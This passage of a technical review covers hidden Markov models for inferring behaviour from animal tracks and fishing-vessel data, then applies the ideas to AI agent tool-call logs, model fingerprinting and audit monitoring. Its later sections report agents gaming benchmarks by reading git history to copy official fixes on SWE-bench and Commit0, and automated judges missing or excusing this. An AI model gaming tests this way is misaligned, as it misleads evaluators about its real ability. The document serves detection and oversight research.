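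These probabilities are more informative than a single chosen number, but they depend on the penalty and the 98-meter threshold. When Rotous and colleagues doubled the penalty, two states became the most probable number at 43%, with four at 24%. They preferred the weaker penalty because a statistical comparison of the two settings strongly favored it and because two states contradicted Pohle and colleagues' findings. Since they chose the penalty partly on the basis of those findings, the agreement on four states is weaker evidence. The threshold is a problem because resting and feeding were less than 98 meters apart in Pohle and colleagues' three-state model, so the prior penalizes a pair of modes that are probably both real.

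The analysis also weakens the case for ICL. In an earlier comparison of models with up to five states, the four-state model had the best ICL, but Rotous and colleagues found that a seven-state model had a better one.

They also simulated data, but only from models of the same form as the ones they fitted. The repulsive and ordinary priors performed about equally well in those tests. Evidence of how the repulsive prior performs when the model is misspecified therefore comes mainly from real data, including a sound recording from a tag on a Cape gannet. On that recording, the ordinary prior gave almost equal support to every number of states from 2 to 42. With the repulsive prior, three states was the most probable number, but its probability was only 13%.

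Experts had already listened to the gannet recording and labeled it as floating, flying or diving, so the researchers could compare the model's states with those labels. The three-state model agreed with the labels fairly well on floating and flying. Its third state included the dives, but also the vigorous flapping after take-off, changes in flight and noise from the device. Without the labels, someone could have named that state "diving" and greatly overestimated how much the bird dived.

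## Deer, fishing vessels and seabirds: checking inferred states against known behavior

Most movement ecologists never find out what their animals were really doing. A few studies, however, had a second source of evidence, such as a collar on a potential mate, an observer on deck or a sensor that registers dives, so researchers could count how often decoding gave the right answer.

### Deer encounters that left no mark on the track

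A male white-tailed deer that finds a receptive female may stay with her for up to three days, and ecologists would like to identify these episodes from his track. Buderman, Gingery and colleagues (2021), in *Caution is warranted when using animal space-use and movement to infer behavioral states*, tested whether this is possible using deer in Pennsylvania forests. Both males and females wore collars that recorded their positions every hour. The researchers counted an encounter whenever a male and a female stayed within 100 m of each other, on average, for at least two consecutive positions. They found 27 encounters between five males and seven females, lasting 7.9 hours on average. They then fitted HMMs with two and three states to the males' tracks alone and checked which states the encounters fell into.

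If the method worked, the models would have assigned most hours of most encounters to the same state, whichever state that was. Instead, they often split a single encounter between states, and the main state differed from one encounter to the next. A stricter definition of an encounter, which also required the pair to move in similar directions at similar speeds, left 18 encounters and gave the same result. Fitting separate models to the early, peak and late breeding season didn't help either.

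Buderman and colleagues attribute this to males having no consistent way of moving when they were with a female. A male may copy her movements, for example, so his track looks like whatever she is doing. Recording positions more often would not solve the problem, because there may be no difference in movement to detect.

Nobody watched these deer, so some encounters may just have been two animals near each other. That would add noise to the results, but the models did no better on the closest encounters than on the more distant ones. A more important limitation is that fitting an HMM without labels picks the states that best explain all of a male's movement, and encounters are a small part of it. The researchers did not train a model on the known encounters, so the tracks could still contain a subtler sign of them.

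### Fishing vessels with observers on board

Fishing crews also search for moving prey, and an observer on board can record what they do. *Hidden Markov Models* (Joo, Bertrand and colleagues, 2013) uses data from 242 trips by Peruvian anchovy vessels. A satellite system recorded each vessel's position about once an hour, and observers noted when it was cruising, searching or fishing. The researchers trained several models on half of the trips and tested them on the other half, repeating this with 20 random splits. Because the models learned from labeled trips, their task was easier than the unsupervised discovery usual in ecology.

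The HMM labeled 79.1% of the time steps correctly. A semi-Markov model, which allows stays in a state to have a typical length, reached 80.3%. A neural network that classified each step separately reached 79.2%, but such classifiers split the trips into too many short stretches and so underestimated how long each activity lasted.

The HMM's results for whole stretches of an activity were less even:

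| Activity | True stretches recovered | Inferred stretches that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Cruising | 87% | 86% |
| Fishing | 85% | 69% |
| Searching | 65% | 56% |

Fishermen had predicted that searching would be hard to recognize, because a vessel's track during a search depends on how many fish they expect in the area. Some searches between two catches also lasted only half an hour, which is less than the time between recorded positions. The semi-Markov model had a better combined score for searching, but its published figures for that activity are inconsistent, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

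Bez, Gloaguen and colleagues (2025), in *Proper account of auto-correlations improves decoding performances of state-space (semi) Markov models*, examined which modeling mistakes reduce decoding accuracy the most. They had records from a trawler whose sensors detected fishing and from another vessel with observers on board. They simulated voyages with properties estimated from these records, then decoded them with both correct and incorrect models.

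Using an ordinary HMM when stays in a state had a typical length barely reduced accuracy. Ignoring the correlation between successive speeds reduced it more. An ordinary HMM treats successive slow readings as separate pieces of evidence, so a slow spell on the way to port can look like strong evidence of fishing. Even together, the two mistakes reduced accuracy by only 3.6% on average.

On data from the real trawler, with a position every 15 minutes, the most flexible model decoded about 70% of the steps correctly, compared with 90% in the matching simulations. That gap is far larger than the loss from any of the simulated mistakes. The trawler's speeds were correlated over more than one step, and its two speed measurements were not independent of each other, so the real data broke several assumptions at once. Even 70% is a poor result for this vessel, because labeling every step "fishing"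 would have scored almost as well. The trawler fished for 24 steps at a time on average, with breaks of 11 steps, so it was fishing about 69% of the time.

### Choosing the time between positions

Positions that are too far apart hide short behaviors, as with the half-hour searches. Recording more often solves that problem but can create others.

Joo and colleagues simulated a vessel's movement second by second and kept only some of the positions. With one position every 30 minutes, the HMM's accuracy, averaged over the activities, was 78%. With one every minute, it fell to 50%, while the semi-Markov model reached 100%. They attribute the drop to the Markov assumption, under which the vessel is equally likely to switch activity at every step, however long it has been in the current one. That assumption is tolerable when an activity lasts two or three steps but unrealistic when it lasts a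 hundred.

This seems to conflict with Bez and colleagues' finding that the semi-Markov structure hardly matters. But their shortest interval was five minutes, at which a typical fishing operation lasted 22 steps, so they may not have tested intervals short enough for the ordinary HMM to fail. In their simulations, shorter intervals generally improved decoding.

Successive readings are also more correlated when positions are recorded more often. When the second vessel was not fishing, its forward speed had a correlation of 0.35 between readings an hour apart and 0.70 between readings five minutes apart. Switching to a shorter interval may therefore require a different model.

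### Seabirds with dive recorders and human observers

Gannets catch fish by plunging into the sea, so a depth sensor can record each attempt. For *Search and foraging behaviors from movement data*, Bennison, Bearhop and colleagues (2017) fitted 17 northern gannets from two colonies with these sensors and GPS loggers that recorded a position every two minutes. They compared several ways of finding "search" behavior in the tracks. The three-state HMM did best, with 81% of the 5,002 dives falling in stretches it labeled as search.

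The HMM had labeled 37 to 42% of all positions as search, so about 40% of the dives would have fallen there by chance. The 81% it captured is about twice that, which is useful but less striking than 81% looks on its own. A clustering method that used step lengths and turning angles but ignored their order captured only 22 to 38% of the dives.

More than half of the stretches that the HMM labeled as search contained no dive (57% at one colony and 63% at the other). The labels may still be correct, since a gannet can search without finding anything. But an ecologist who treated every search stretch as feeding would badly overestimate how often the birds tried to catch fish.

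Terns are small enough and fly close enough to shore that people can follow them by boat. *Validating hidden Markov models for seabird behavioural inference* (Akeresola, Butler and colleagues, 2024) used data from such trips at nine British and Irish Sea colonies. One observer kept the bird in sight while another noted its behavior, and the boat's GPS approximated the bird's position. Two-state HMMs distinguished foraging from other flight with 71 to 87% accuracy while the terns were feeding chicks, but 54 to 70% while they were incubating eggs. The foraging bouts that the models missed lasted only a few seconds.

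This test is probably generous, because the labels and the model rely on some of the same evidence. The observers defined foraging as an erratic flight course in search of food, and the HMM also identifies it by slow, twisting flight. Good agreement shows that the HMM can replace a person judging the shape of a flight path, which is easier than detecting whether a bird has caught something.

### Why a better fit need not decode better

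Akeresola and colleagues compared seven models, some of which let individual birds differ or made movement depend on distance from the colony. AIC varied widely between the models, but their decoding accuracy hardly differed.

Bez and colleagues explain why this can happen. AIC and BIC depend on the likelihood, which measures how well a model fits the recorded movement, not whether the most probable sequence of states is the true one. A more accurate distribution for the lengths of fast steps can improve the fit at thousands of steps without changing the state assigned to any of them. Residual checks have the same limitation because they also compare the model only with the recorded data.

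In the extreme case, two behaviors produce exactly the same movement. A model could then describe the track perfectly and pass every residual check, but its labels for the two behaviors would still be guesses. The deer encounters may be close to this case.

### How rare and brief behaviors get lost

Ruiz-Suarez, Leos-Barajas and Morales (2021), in *Hidden Markov and semi-Markov models*, say HMMs are powerful classifiers because they use the fact that observations close in time probably come from the same state. This helps with detecting long stays in a state but makes short ones harder to detect.

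The slow and fast animal from the first worked example shows how. It stays in its state with probability 0.9, and a long step has probability 0.1 in the slow state and 0.7 in the fast one. Suppose it makes a single fast dash during a long slow stretch, and the collar records one long step. Global decoding compares two explanations:

- slow throughout: 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081
- a switch to fast and back: 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.007

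Switching states twice is so improbable that decoding labels the one-step dash "slow". It also labels two long steps in a row "slow" (0.0073 for slow against 0.0044 for fast). Only when there are three in a row does it label them "fast" (0.0007 for slow against 0.0028 for fast).

Rarity causes a different problem, as a study of red-billed tropicbirds shows. Saldanha, Cox and colleagues (2023), in *Animal behaviour on the move*, tracked these seabirds from Cabo Verde on 1,084 trips, recording a position every five minutes. On 151 of the trips, the birds also carried sensors that detected salt water, dives or body movement. The researchers used the sensor data to label 53,153 positions as resting on the water (76%), traveling (22%) or foraging (2%), and required at least one dive for foraging.

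A three-state HMM fitted to all the trips without these labels was right for 77% of the labeled positions, while labeling every position "resting" would have been right for 76%. The HMM identified 26% of the foraging positions, and only 3% of the positions it labeled as foraging were correct. In a similar fit to the trips with sensors, more than four fifths of the positions labeled as foraging came from birds resting on the water.

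Average accuracy hides this because it would drop by at most about two percentage points even if the model missed every foraging position. Similarly, Bennison and colleagues trained a machine-learning model to predict gannets' dives directly, and it found only 222 of the 1,001 dives in the test data. It was still right 84.3% of the time, but a model that never predicted a dive would have scored 84.8%.

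The tropicbird and gannet results are clear only when researchers report both sensitivity (the share of true cases the model finds) and precision (the share of its detections that are correct) for each behavior. Precision can be very low for a rare behavior even if the model seldom mistakes other behaviors for it, because those other behaviors are so much more common.

The sensor labels are also imperfect. About 16% of the positions with sensor data were too ambiguous to label, and these may well be the hardest for the HMM to classify too. Tropicbirds can catch flying fish in the air without diving, so some of the apparent false alarms could be real foraging.

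### What a small share of labels can fix

When researchers know the behavior at some time steps, they can give it to the model and use the model to infer the rest. Bouderbala and colleagues call this semi-supervised learning.

In the forward algorithm, a label sets the weights of all other states at that step to zero. In the first worked example, the animal had a 94% probability of being fast after a short step and two long ones. If an observer had seen that it was slow at the second step, the probability that it was fast at the third would be only 44%. Labels also change the fitted model, because the emission distributions and transition matrix must also fit the known states.

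Saldanha and colleagues tried this in two ways. They added labels for 9% of the positions from all trips, and for up to 75% in a separate analysis of the trips with sensors. Both times, they tested the models on labeled positions they had held back.

| Measure | All trips: no labels | All trips: 9% labeled | Sensor trips: no labels | Sensor trips: 75% labeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 77% | 85% | 74% | 93% |
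| Resting: sensitivity | 76% | 86% | 73% | 96% |
| Foraging: sensitivity | 26% | 37% | 26% | 21% |
| Foraging: precision | 3% | 6% | 3% | 13% |

Labels from sensors on only about one trip in seven improved overall accuracy by eight percentage points. Most of the improvement came from confusing resting with foraging less often. On the trips with sensors, the number of resting positions mislabeled as foraging fell from about 1,030 to 105 per test.

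This improvement also shows that a model can infer behavior more accurately while fitting the movement data less well. If the search without labels found the best fit to the GPS data, adding labels could not have improved that fit and probably worsened it.

The model still identified foraging poorly. With 9% labeled, each test contained about 120 foraging positions, and the model found 44 of them. It also mislabeled about 675 of the roughly 5,200 other positions (13%) as foraging. More labels did not help it find more foraging, and its sensitivity was slightly lower with 75% labeled than with none.

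The reason is that tropicbirds often feed while traveling. With more labels, the model's step lengths for foraging became more like those for traveling, because the labels tied that state to actual foraging. A dive lasts about 1.4 seconds and the positions were five minutes apart, so most of the movement in a "foraging" interval wasn't part of a dive. Although labels can correct a model that has attached a state to the wrong behavior, they can't separate behaviors whose measurements don't differ.

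Keeping only the positions the model classified with more than 90% probability did not solve this either. On the trips with sensors and the most labels, overall accuracy rose to 98%, but only 12% of the remaining foraging detections were correct. The model's probabilities assume that its description of each state is right, so a classification can have a high probability and still be wrong.

If labels are scarce but the behaviors differ, giving the labels more influence may help. In an ordinary likelihood, a few labeled steps can have little effect beside thousands of unlabeled ones. *Incorporating sparse labels into hidden Markov models using weighted likelihoods improves accuracy* therefore changes their relative weight, using killer whale foraging as a motivating case.

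Labels from one group of animals may not work for another. When Bennison and colleagues applied the dive model trained at one gannet colony to birds from the other, its agreement with the recorded dives was close to chance. The species and sensors were the same, but the birds moved differently. Even a model trained on well-labeled data therefore needs checking against known behavior in the animals it will be used on.

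For tropicbirds, Saldanha and colleagues suggest that separating resting from all other behavior may be enough. The birds seem to look for food throughout their flights, so a map of where they fly may show their feeding grounds better than a map of the positions an HMM labels as foraging.

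## Tool-call records: separating an agent's habits from its software and task

The harness (the software that gives a language model its prompts, tools and loop of steps) records every tool call exactly, so an agent's log has no equivalent of GPS error. But the harness also determines which tools are available, and the task determines which of them are useful. To learn about the model from its log, researchers have to work out which patterns come from the model and which would appear with any model in the same setup.

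### From messages to an automaton

To build their model with one state per symbol, Cho and colleagues first put the recorded sequences into a tree, where two runs share a branch until their actions differ. They then merge all the points that follow the same action. In the sequence "user, search, edit, search, execute", the two searches are separate points in the tree but become one state, which creates a loop from search to edit and back. Finally, they drop any transition that occurred only once in the dataset, unless it is the only way out of its state.

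The result is a finite automaton, a map of which actions can directly follow which. The twelve datasets, which include coding, web browsing and customer service, gave automata with 7 to 43 states. A program replays a new run by following it through the map and counting the share of steps that the map allows. On runs not used to build the map, this share was at least 99.7% for every dataset. The map does constrain the order of actions, since it rejected at least 99.9% of real sequences after the researchers had shuffled them. It is worse at detecting omissions. When the researchers deleted a single action from a real sequence, the map still accepted the sequence in 2 to 39% of cases, depending on the dataset, so an agent that skips a check can leave a log that looks normal.

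None of these states is hidden. An agent that has just run its first test and one that has run the same failing test ten times are both in the state "execute". If the second agent has switched to a different mode, such as giving up on an honest fix, the automaton cannot represent that.

The states still help predict failure. For each run, Cho and colleagues calculate how often it visited each state, how long its messages were, how often errors occurred and how improbable its transitions were. They train a classifier on runs with known outcomes and report its accuracy as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. On held-out runs, AUROC ranged from 0.70 for a set of synthetic coding tasks to 0.94 for customer service at a telecom company.

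Predicting failure was partly easy for the coding agent SWE-agent, because the strongest predictor was whether the run ever reached the "submit" action. The AUROC was 0.80, but it was only 0.66 about a quarter of the way through a run, when a warning would come early. A simple live monitor for the same agent had an F1 score (a combination of precision and sensitivity) of 0.904. Flagging every run would have scored 0.914, because 84% of the runs failed.

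### One automaton for four models

Three of the datasets come from tau2-bench, a customer-service benchmark on which GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1-mini, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the same tasks. A single automaton built from all four models' runs replayed each model's runs perfectly. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence that the harness shapes behavior on these tasks more than the model does.

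The perfect score is weak evidence, because the automaton includes nearly every transition that any of the four models made. In a harder test, an automaton built from one model's runs allowed an average of 96.2% of another model's steps on airline tasks, 97.2% on retail and 99.0% on telecom. These figures are high, so the models mostly choose from the same set of transitions.

However, replay ignores how often each transition occurs. Suppose that after an edit, model A runs a test 80% of the time and model B does so 20% of the time, and that each otherwise makes another edit. Both models have the same automaton, so it replays either model's runs perfectly. But each edit followed by a test multiplies the odds in favor of A by four, and each edit not followed by one divides them by four. If a test follows eight of the ten edits in a run, the record is 4<sup>6</sup>, or 4,096, times as probable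 under A as under B.

Similarly, successful and failed runs in the tau2-bench data produce identical automata, yet the classifier told them apart with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.94. It had to rely on transition frequencies and features such as message length, all of which replay discards.

### Recognizing a model from its actions

Several groups have shown that a log can reveal which model was running, so the harness does not determine everything an agent does. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared ten coding agents on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software issues. A classifier attributed unseen runs to the right agent 85.7% of the time, compared with 11.1% by chance, although that chance rate implies nine candidates, not ten. Often a single pair of consecutive actions was distinctive. In Claude 4's runs, for example, 60% of transitions went from reading one file to reading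 another.

Seven of these agents used the same harness, and the other three each had their own. Two of those three, Agentless and Moatless, follow largely fixed procedures, and the classifier recognized them almost perfectly. Claude 3.5's signature was going from a test to an edit in SWE-agent, but from one test to another in Agentless. So part of the 85.7% comes from recognizing the software. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which shared a harness, were the hardest to tell apart.

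The best evidence in that comparison that the model itself affects behavior comes from a smaller model trained on Claude 3.7's runs. The smaller model ran in the same harness as Claude 3.7 and had the same signature, creating a file and then running a test. The two models' action frequencies differed about half as much as those of other pairs. Habits therefore seem to pass from one model to another through training.

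In *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories*, Badertdinov and Golubev (2026) tested recognition on a much larger scale, with 143,209 runs from 117 models. They summarized each setup (a model with its harness and settings) in a profile of eight numbers. Four measure the shares of exploring, reading, writing and testing, and the others measure how varied the actions were and how carefully the agent checked its work. The profile contained no timings, tool names or outcomes. They then split the code repositories into two halves, computed each setup's profile on both, and looked for the closest profile in the other half. For the 107 setups that shared a generic harness, the closest profile belonged to the same setup 85.5% of the time, compared with about 1% for guessing.

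Not every model had attempted the same tasks, so some of these matches could be due to differences in tasks. In a second test, 16 setups attempted the same 111 tasks in five programming languages. Profiles from three of the languages identified the right setup in the other two 90.3% of the time, compared with 6.25% by chance. Differences in tasks can't explain that result, although a setup's harness or settings may have contributed to it. Both tests also averaged over many runs, which makes identifying a model easier than it would be from a single run.

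In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) identified models from single sessions. They had 14 models browse Wikipedia and Amazon through the same harness while a script on the page logged clicks, scrolls and key presses. Their classifier's F1 score, averaged over the models, was 73 to 79% depending on the task, compared with about 7% by chance. The paper's headline figure of 96% is for the most recognizable model. Average F1 rose with the length of the record, from 27% after 10 events to 56% after 50 and 72% after 100.

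The classifier relied mainly on timing, such as how long a model waited before its first action and how much its pauses varied. Adding random delays between actions sharply reduced its accuracy. Retraining on delayed sessions restored most of that accuracy, and the retrained classifier relied more on which keys the model pressed and where it clicked. Timing may not reliably identify a model, because a model's speed also depends on the computers that run it. Lugoloobi and colleagues changed the serving software for three models and could still identify them well, but they did not vary the hardware or its location.

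### How much one agent varies between runs

An agent can take quite different steps on the same task from one run to the next, so two different logs may come from the same agent. Badertdinov and Golubev measured this variation and compared 60 pairs of setups that used the same harness but different models, and had success rates within one percentage point of each other. Every pair differed detectably on at least two of six measures, which included the number of actions and the number of tests run, and 96.7% differed on at least three.

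They then split repeated runs of a single setup into random halves and compared the halves as if they came from different agents. The halves differed on at least one measure 30.5% of the time, but on at least three only 0.8% of the time. For an auditor checking an agent after a software update, one changed measure is therefore weak evidence of a real change, while three would be good evidence.

### Which steps are possible and how often they occur

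The harness may fix which steps can occur, while the model affects how often and how quickly they occur. This would explain how different models can share an automaton and still have distinct fingerprints. The evidence supports the first part fairly well. Automata built from one model's records allowed all but 1 to 4% of other models' steps, and some of the exceptions may be rare transitions that a longer record would have included.

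The harness also affects how often a model uses each editing method. Badertdinov and Golubev found that Claude Opus 4.7 made 37% of its edits with the built-in editing tool in the generic harness and 92% in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. Models differ within the same harness too: in the generic one, GPT-5.5 made 69% of its edits by writing Python scripts, compared with 5% for Opus 4.7.

If each model had its own habits regardless of the harness, a classifier trained in one harness should work in another. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested this, along with changes of task and website:

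| Difference between training and test sessions | Average F1 | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| None (14 models) | 73–79% | 7% |
| Different task, same website (14 models) | 41–56% | 7% |
| Different website (14 models) | 26–30% | 7% |
| Different harness, same task (6 models) | 10–21% | 17% |

Changing the harness reduced the classifier's score to roughly chance. Training it on sessions from both harnesses brought the score back to 74–81%. So a model is recognizable in either harness, but by different signs in each. The harness limits which actions an agent can take, and the model and harness together determine how often it takes each one.

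This explanation combines results from different agents doing different tasks. To test it directly, one could try to identify which of the four tau2-bench models produced each of the runs that their shared automaton replays.

### Circumstances that can pass for modes

Leaving the time of day out of the model for the Florida panther tracks produced extra states. For agents, the obvious covariates are the task, the harness, the prompt, the settings and the other agents involved. Whoever runs the agent knows most of these, whereas panther researchers don't know when a panther meets an uncollared neighbor.

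The prompt can greatly change how models' behavior differs. When Lugoloobi and colleagues told models to follow a fixed browsing procedure on a shopping task, the F1 score of a classifier trained on sessions with the original prompts fell from 0.92 to 0.44. Retraining on sessions with the new prompt raised it to 0.96, so the models still differed, but in other ways.

An agent's actions also depend on its settings, including the reasoning effort that many models let the user choose. Badertdinov and Golubev report that raising this setting from lowest to highest for Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code increased the average run from 31 actions to 54. The share of runs in which the agent inspected its changes after the last edit rose from 13% to 67%. An HMM fitted to a mixture of these runs could easily find a "careful" state and a "careless" one, even though the runs differed only in the effort setting.

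An agent may also copy what its teammates do. Suppose, for example, that agents cheat in 5% of runs when they work alone and in 50% after seeing a teammate cheat.

The panther model's device for time of day works here too. Let n be 1 if the agent has seen a teammate cheat and 0 otherwise. The two rates then correspond to

Pr(agent cheats) = exp(−2.94 + 2.94n) / (1 + exp(−2.94 + 2.94n))

which is 0.05 when n is 0 and 0.50 when n is 1. Seeing a teammate cheat multiplies the odds of cheating by about 19. If half of the agents in a set of logs had seen this, an analysis that left out n would estimate a cheating rate of about 28%, which describes neither group. An HMM without this covariate would treat the start of cheating as a spontaneous switch between states.

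If the effect lasted into later tasks, the covariate would have to record whether an agent had ever seen a cheat. An auditor might then need the logs from the agent's earlier tasks and from its teammates.

Researchers can also vary an agent's circumstances on purpose instead of adjusting for them afterwards. *Who Is Behind the Harness?* (2026) uses three pairs of coding tasks to identify the model behind a coding agent. The pairs concern whether the agent verifies a change, how it responds to a failed command, and what it does when the instructions conflict with the tests. One condition differs between the two tasks in each pair. The method keeps both results, not just the difference between them, because the difference is zero whether an agent shows a behavior in both tasks or in neither. Paired tasks like these can also reveal dispositions that ordinary work would not trigger.

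### A hidden Markov model of right and wrong answers

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*, applied an HMM to language models' successes and failures on successive tasks, rather than to tool calls. They suspected that failures cluster during a long conversation, for example because an early error affects later answers. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 one long conversation of reading questions, which they call reasoning, and another of programming tasks, with all earlier tasks and answers still visible to the model. Each hidden state in the HMM has its own success probability for each type of task.

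To choose the number of states, they fitted models to the first 70% of each conversation and calculated the log-probability of the results in the remaining 30%. The table shows how many points higher or lower each larger model scored than the single-state model.

| Conversation | Two states | Three states | Four states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, reasoning | +0.20 | +0.21 | +0.22 |
| Claude, coding | −1.58 | −1.51 | −1.41 |
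| GPT-5.2, reasoning | −0.17 | −0.18 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5.2, coding | +0.23 | +0.27 | +0.29 |

A model with one state, and so no hidden switching, best predicted the results for Claude's coding and GPT-5.2's reasoning. For the other two conversations, four states scored highest, but Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues chose three because the fourth added too little to justify the extra computation. They warn against taking three as the true number of states.

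Going from one state to three improved the scores by only 0.21 and 0.27 points, which makes the whole held-out record about 1.2 and 1.3 times as probable. This is very little evidence for any hidden switching, and the data hardly distinguish two states from three. The researchers attribute the different numbers of states to stronger dependence between successive answers in some conversations, but score differences this small could easily be due to chance.

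The three states for Claude's reasoning look meaningful. Their success rates were 95%, 66% and 16%, and their average stays, calculated from the transition matrix, were about 45, 21 and 16 tasks. This looks like a model with good and bad spells, but the same pattern could appear if difficult questions came in clusters, in which case the states would describe the questions and not Claude.

The paper mainly argues that treating answers as independent makes estimates of reliability overconfident. For Claude's reasoning, the HMM gave a much wider interval for the success rate. But when the researchers shuffled the order of the results and refitted the HMM with three states, the interval stayed about as wide (0.228, compared with 0.218 before). Shuffling removes any dependence on earlier answers, so most of the width must come from the extra states. A simulation in the paper also suggests this,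 because the HMM's interval was 0.146 wide when outcomes were independent, while the simpler model's was 0.026.

### Testing the Markov assumption

Whether the states are hidden or visible, these models assume that the next state depends only on the current one. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proposes two tests of this assumption for agents. The method groups similar steps into states, then estimates the probabilities of moving between them and of ending in success or failure. The first test compares the predicted and observed distributions of the number of steps to success, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The second uses AIC to check whether a model in which the next state depends on the last two states is better. The method accepts a model only if it passes both tests.

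Simulations showed that the second test is essential, because a model can predict when agents succeed and still be wrong about how they do so. On 30 simulated datasets that met the Markov assumption, the method accepted every model. On 15 datasets in which the next state also depended on the state before the current one, the first test rejected none of the models and the second rejected all 15.

The models also passed on held-out runs for seven types of agent, with success curves within 5.3 percentage points of the observed ones. But the public data lacked the necessary detail about each step, so these runs were synthetic, generated by a Markov chain. They show that the method recovers a Markov chain when there is one, but the authors acknowledge that this does not prove that real agents' logs are Markov.

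Cho and colleagues' real logs suggest that an agent's last action doesn't contain all the information useful for predicting its next one. For SWE-agent, predicting the next action from the last one alone left an average uncertainty of 1.07 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. A model using a longer history reduced this to 0.69 bits. Hidden states could explain some of the improvement, but so could an omitted covariate such as the type of task.

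### Matching states after a refit or an update

The numbering of an HMM's states is arbitrary, so an auditor has to work out again which state is which after every refit. Suppose state 3 mostly contains edits to test files and the auditor sets an alert for it. After the next refit, state 3 could be ordinary debugging, and the alert would flag harmless runs and miss the edits it was meant to catch.

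Cho and colleagues' states avoid this problem because each is named after an action. But a harness update that renames a tool or splits it in two changes the states. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* keeps labels consistent across resampled data by assigning each step to the nearest of the original groups. The uncertainty intervals were wider when the method formed new groups each time, so keeping the original groups leaves out some of the uncertainty about what the states are.

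For a simple refit, the auditor can keep a reference set of runs, decode them with both the old and the new HMM, and pair the states that cover the same steps. If a new state has no good counterpart, the auditor needs to interpret it afresh instead of reusing the closest old name.

An update to the language model is harder to handle, because the agent's behavior may have changed and the reference runs show only how it behaved before. Badertdinov and Golubev compared models in the same harness and found that Claude Opus 4.6 made 7% of its file reads with a command that prints selected lines, while Opus 4.7 made 59% that way. The average run shrank from 24 actions with GPT-5.4 to 13 with GPT-5.6 Sol. After such a change, a state that once meant "reading whole files" might disappear or cover something else. The auditor then needs new runs with known behavior, much as the gannet researchers needed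 labeled dives from each colony.

Producing those labels automatically can introduce errors where an auditor most needs accuracy. Badertdinov and Golubev compared their labeling rules with the consensus of six language models on 500 actions. The rules matched the consensus on the kind of action 82% of the time, but on the kind of file affected, such as a test file or other code, only 77% of the time.

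An outside auditor may not know that the model has changed. Lugoloobi and colleagues tested whether their classifier could flag sessions from a model that was not in its training data. It did better than chance for most models, but often not by much. Seed-2.0-Lite was one of the easiest models to identify when the classifier had been trained on it, but when it was left out of training, the classifier did worse than chance at flagging it on three of the four tasks.

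## Benchmark cheating found by comparing groups of agents

In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) looked for cheating by comparing groups of agents. Their software finds the kinds of action that one group takes unusually often, and a person then decides whether any of them is a problem. This doesn't require choosing a number of states, as an HMM does, or knowing roughly what misbehavior to look for, as an automated judge does.

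The researchers had reason to distrust automated judges. On SWE-bench, some agents had run "git log", a command that lists a repository's recorded changes, and found the official fix there. When the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.6 one of these commands, it called the command "a routine investigation step" and recognized the cheating only after they described the exploit. Their post *Hodoscope visualization for efficient human supervision* adds that judges often accept a cheating agent's own justification.

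### From tool calls to a map

The software first has a language model summarize each action in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for the apparent reason. The prompt tells the model not to name files, libraries or functions, so reading 21 lines of a web framework is summarized as "Read a range of lines from a source file" and "For inspecting surrounding logic". The same action in a physics library should get almost the same summary. Without this step, actions tend to group by project instead of by behavior.

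The second line is the summarizer's guess at a motive, which the action log doesn't contain. A reviewer can check it against the original tool call. Results also depend on how finely actions are categorized. *TraceML* (2026) compared two agents with people working on the same machine-learning problems. With coarse categories, one agent, Codex, was about as close to the best people as groups of people were to each other. Finer categories revealed differences that the coarse ones missed.

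A second model then converts each summary into an embedding, a list of 3,072 numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. A method called t-SNE places the embeddings on a flat map, keeping close neighbors together. To stop the largest group from dominating the layout, the software duplicates actions from smaller groups before running t-SNE and discards the copies afterwards.

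Next, it estimates each group's density by putting a small bell-shaped hill on every action and averaging the hills. The density is high where a group's actions crowd together, and each group's total is 1 however many actions it has. For group g at point p on the map, with K groups in total, the software calculates

Δ<sub>g</sub>(p) = f<sub>g</sub>(p) − [1/(K − 1)] × Σ<sub>g′≠g</sub> f<sub>g′</sub>(p)

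Here f<sub>g</sub> is the density of group g, and the second term is the average density of the other groups. Suppose three agents have densities of 0.09, 0.02 and 0.01 at some point. The difference for the first agent is 0.09 − 0.015 = 0.075, and the map shows the area in red. For the second agent it is 0.02 − 0.05 = −0.03, and the area is blue.

A reviewer can click on points in the red areas or follow a ranked list. The list starts with the action that has the largest density difference. After that, each action's score is a weight based on its density difference, multiplied by its distance from the nearest action already on the list. Including distance keeps the list from repeatedly showing the same kind of action.

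### Three benchmarks

Commit0 gives an agent a software library with most of the code removed and asks it to write the missing parts. Zhong and colleagues compared 15 models and found that git commands stood out for one of them, MiniMax-M2.5. Each repository still contained its full history, and the agent was looking up the deleted code there and copying it back. Nobody had reported this flaw before. Commands that exploited the history made up 17.3% of MiniMax-M2.5's 940 actions.

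Neubig (2026) reports in *Analyzing and Improving the OpenHands Index* that OpenHands, which runs these evaluations, fixed the problem by removing the history, then tested the models again.

| Model | Score before | Score after | Runtime before | Runtime after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 50.0% | 18.8% | 376 s | 1,404 s |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 25.0% | 12.5% | 826 s | 2,947 s |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 62.5% | 50.0% | 838 s | 1,079 s |
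| DeepSeek-V3.2-Reasoner | 31.2% | 18.8% | 1,411 s | 1,033 s |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 18.8% | 6.2% | 2,314 s | 2,921 s |

The evidence is strong for MiniMax-M2.5, which lost most of its score and took almost four times as long after the repair, but weaker for the other models. All the scores are multiples of 1/16, which fits a test set of 16 repositories. If there were 16, MiniMax-M2.5 went from eight solved to three, and the other models each lost two. For any one model, a loss of two could be ordinary variation between runs, and DeepSeek's model got faster after the repair. Neubig takes the drops to mean that several models had used the history to some degree.

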